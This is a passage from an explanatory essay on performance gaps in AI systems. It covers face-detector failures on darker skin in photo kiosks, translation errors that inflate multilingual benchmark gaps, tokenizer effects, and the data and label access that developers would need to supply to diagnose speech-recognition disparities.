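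The most informative design changes both the images and the software. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) had 624 volunteers use two automatic photo kiosks designed for travellers. System A failed to capture a usable image of 0.32% of the volunteers, and System B of 7.05%. They measured skin lightness with an instrument. After they adjusted for age, glasses and head coverings, System B's predicted failure rate was 0.45% for the lightest skin and 8.03% for the darkest.

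A kiosk has to find a face in the picture before it can do anything else, and System B used an old, free face detector from the OpenCV software library. The researchers suspected this detector, so they ran three free detectors on the photographs from System A and on a second set from a controlled enrolment desk.

| Images | OpenCV's older detector | Dlib detector | Neural network detector |
|---|---|---|---|
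| Enrolment desk | 0.32% not found | 0% | 0% |
| System A | 8.36% not found | 4.02% | 0% |

The OpenCV detector failed about as often on System A's images as System B had failed in the live test. OpenCV's predicted failure rate on these images rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest, although the second figure has a standard error of 8 percentage points. The neural network found the faces of all 622 people in the same images, so its true failure rate is probably below about 0.5%. System A's images therefore contained enough information to find dark-skinned faces, but the older detectors failed to use it.

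Image capture still mattered, because the older detectors did well on the enrolment images. Those images were taken with a different camera, and staff had also asked people to remove glasses and head coverings and stand in front of a grey background. The comparison shows that controlled conditions hid the fault, but not which condition was responsible. A supplier could therefore test a detector on photographs like these and find no problem.

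Replacing the detector would fix most of the gap whatever caused it, which is often all a buyer needs to know. The test does not show why the older detectors fail on dark skin. Their training photographs may have included few dark-skinned people, or the simple patterns of light and dark they use may show up less clearly on dark skin. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train the same type of detector on a different mix of faces.

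### The same questions in different languages

Language models such as GPT-5 often score lower in other languages than in English. People usually attribute this to having less training text in those languages, but translation errors in the tests could also contribute. Most of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, written in English and then translated. A bad translation can make a test label wrong, because the recorded answer no longer fits the question. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) documents such errors in translations of two widely used benchmarks, where translators handled the questions and answer options separately.

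*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) checked a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. One German version reduced the price of every additional glass instead of "every second glass", which changes the answer. The standard scoring program also made errors. French writers may write two thousand as 2.000, which the program read as 2. The researchers corrected the questions and the program separately and rescored the models. The table gives GPT-5's results.

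| Questions | Scoring program | English | French | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 97.6% | 80.0% | 17.6 points |
| Original | Corrected | 97.6% | 90.0% | 7.6 points |
| Corrected | Original | 99.6% | 88.0% | 11.6 points |
| Corrected | Corrected | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 points |

The last gap is three questions out of 250. The model did not change, so more French training text could hardly have closed a gap that the test had created.

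The correction method somewhat favours this conclusion. The researchers looked for questions that most strong models got wrong, retranslated them with another model and checked whether models could solve them. If not, they tried again or rewrote the question. This finds faulty translations, but it could also remove questions that were correct but harder in that language. The test is also now too easy to distinguish the best models.

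Gaps that remain after the correction are more informative. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili on the corrected questions. GPT-5 scored 98.4% on the same Swahili questions, so they must be answerable and the smaller model's gap is real. The cause could be too little Swahili training text, how the model splits Swahili words, or its size.

Larger gaps remained after reviewers edited a harder benchmark. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) examined 165 tasks that require a model to search the web and use other tools, machine-translated into five languages. In one Arabic task, the translation had turned the country code CUB, for Cuba, into the word for a lion cub. Reviewers edited at least 81% of the tasks in each language, and the scores of three leading models then rose by 10.9 to 32.7 points. The remaining gaps to English ranged from 3.1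 points for GPT-5.4 in German to 30.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 in Arabic.

The corrected tasks no longer match the English ones exactly. Reviewers replaced American roads and units with local ones and adjusted the difficulty, so some of the gain may come from easier tasks. The researchers work for a translation company, which has an interest in showing that careful translation matters. With 165 tasks, a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. But all three models still scored at least 19 points lower in Arabic than in English. Possible reasons include weaker Arabic in the models, less information on the Arabic web and faults the reviewers missed.

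Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated how much translation errors lower accuracy without correcting the translations. They had four language models mark errors in 651 machine-translated questions and compared the marks with eight other models' answers. After accounting for whether a model had solved the English original, accuracy was 5.6 to 7.5 points lower on questions with a marked error. One of the four marking models found errors in 63% of cases, which implies a loss of about 4 points across the whole test.

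These figures are correlations, and a long or complicated question may be harder both to translate and to answer. The markers were also unreliable, as even the best agreed only moderately with professional translators. The ranking of the eight models barely changed when the researchers estimated their scores without translation errors. A translated benchmark can therefore be good enough for choosing between models but still exaggerate the gap between languages.

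### Tokenizers and training text

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Tokenizers built mainly from English text cut other languages into smaller pieces. With one used in Meta's Llama models, each token covers about 4.9 characters of English but 3.6 to 3.8 characters of Spanish, French or Portuguese. A developer who trains on a billion tokens of each language therefore gives the model about a quarter less Spanish text than English.

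Outsiders can count tokens whenever a developer publishes its tokenizer. *The Token Tax* (2025) compares tokens per word with accuracy across ten models and five subjects. Languages with more tokens per word had lower accuracy in all 50 comparisons, and African languages trailed English by 30 points on average. The 50 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same languages. Languages with little training text also tend to get more tokens per word, so the lower accuracy could come from the tokenizer or from a shortage of text.

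*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports that tokenizers built with equal amounts of text and the same vocabulary size still split some languages much more finely than others. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 25 pairs of training runs, with the runs in each pair differing in one tokenizer setting. Building the tokenizer from English text alone did the most harm across 31 languages. But every run used the same number of tokens, so models with finer splitting were also trained on less text, and the harm combines both effects.

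Researchers can separate these causes by training small stand-ins for the commercial models. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained English and Spanish models from scratch and removed the differences between them step by step. They tested the models on multiple-choice science questions. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the highest as its answer, using either the raw score or one adjusted for the option's length. The table gives the English model's lead in percentage points for the smallest models, which have one billion parameters. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

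| Change | Lead, adjusted for length | Lead, raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama tokenizer, different text for each language | 14.3 | – |
| A tokenizer built for each language | 11.8 | – |
| The same training text, translated into Spanish | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Instructions in Spanish instead of English | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Five worked examples before each question | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Up to six wordings of each answer option | 2.5 | −0.3 |

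On the adjusted score, the tokenizer accounted for 2.5 points and the training text for another 5.9. These gains could differ if the researchers made the changes in a different order. They also vary by language. A language-specific tokenizer raised the Portuguese model's score by almost 7 points and the French model's by less than one. The third row doesn't separate the effect of the amount of good text from that of its subject matter, because translation gave the Spanish model the same content as the English one. More ordinary Spanish web pages might not have had the same effect.

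The remaining steps changed only the test. Janeiro and colleagues argue that the models had the same knowledge, so the rest of the gap came from wording. To check this without changing language, they trained another English model on text translated into Spanish and back. It scored 2.3 points below the ordinary English model, and using several wordings for each answer cut the difference to 0.1 points.

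That is good evidence that wording matters, but "the same knowledge" is an assumption, since translation can lose names and details. On trivia questions that required a written answer, the smallest English model still led by 4.4 points after the corrections. Janeiro and colleagues attribute this to incomplete lists of accepted answers, but the Spanish model may also have learned less. The gap never closed on the length-adjusted score, and choosing the scoring method that brings it closest to zero would hide a real difference in what the models learned.

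Stand-ins also differ from the commercial models in size and training. The researchers found similar wording effects in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, so those effects probably carry over. The effect of the training text may not, because a commercial model learns many languages at once and can use what it read in English to answer in Spanish. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes many language gaps to design choices such as tokenizers rather than to the difficulty of the languages, but how much each choice contributes in a particular commercial model is unknown.

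### What the developer would have to supply

A developer's records could show how much training data came from each group, and public text collections offer a rough guide. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open collections. They also say that common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream English. A company that uses similar collections and filters may have the same shortage, but only its records could confirm this.

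Even complete records would show only the group's share of the training data, not how that share affects performance. Mojarad and Tang also describe work on Irish in which a speech system trained on equal amounts of each dialect still performed unequally across them. To measure the effect, the developer would have to retrain as in the hospital example, adding speech by Black speakers in one run and the same amount by white speakers in another. The outsiders should choose the test phrases and keep them secret until training is finished, so that the phrases cannot end up in the training data.

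The developer would also have to give outsiders access to its training labels. Suppose its transcribers routinely wrote "she is happy" when the speaker said "she happy". The model would learn to insert the verb. An outsider cannot tell from the output whether the verb came from these transcripts or from a language model trained on standard written English. Checking a random sample of the transcripts against their recordings would show whether the transcribers had added the verb.

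When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, outsiders can test some of the causes themselves by continuing the training on new examples. If a few hours of African American English closed most of the gap, the model had probably been trained on too little of it. But the new transcripts would also teach the model the evaluator's spelling and grammar conventions, which could lower the measured error without improving recognition. To check for this, the evaluator could train a second copy of the original model on the same transcripts, paired with recordings of white speakers reading them aloud. Both copies would learn the same conventions and wording, so any difference in their improvement would reflect the sound of the speech.
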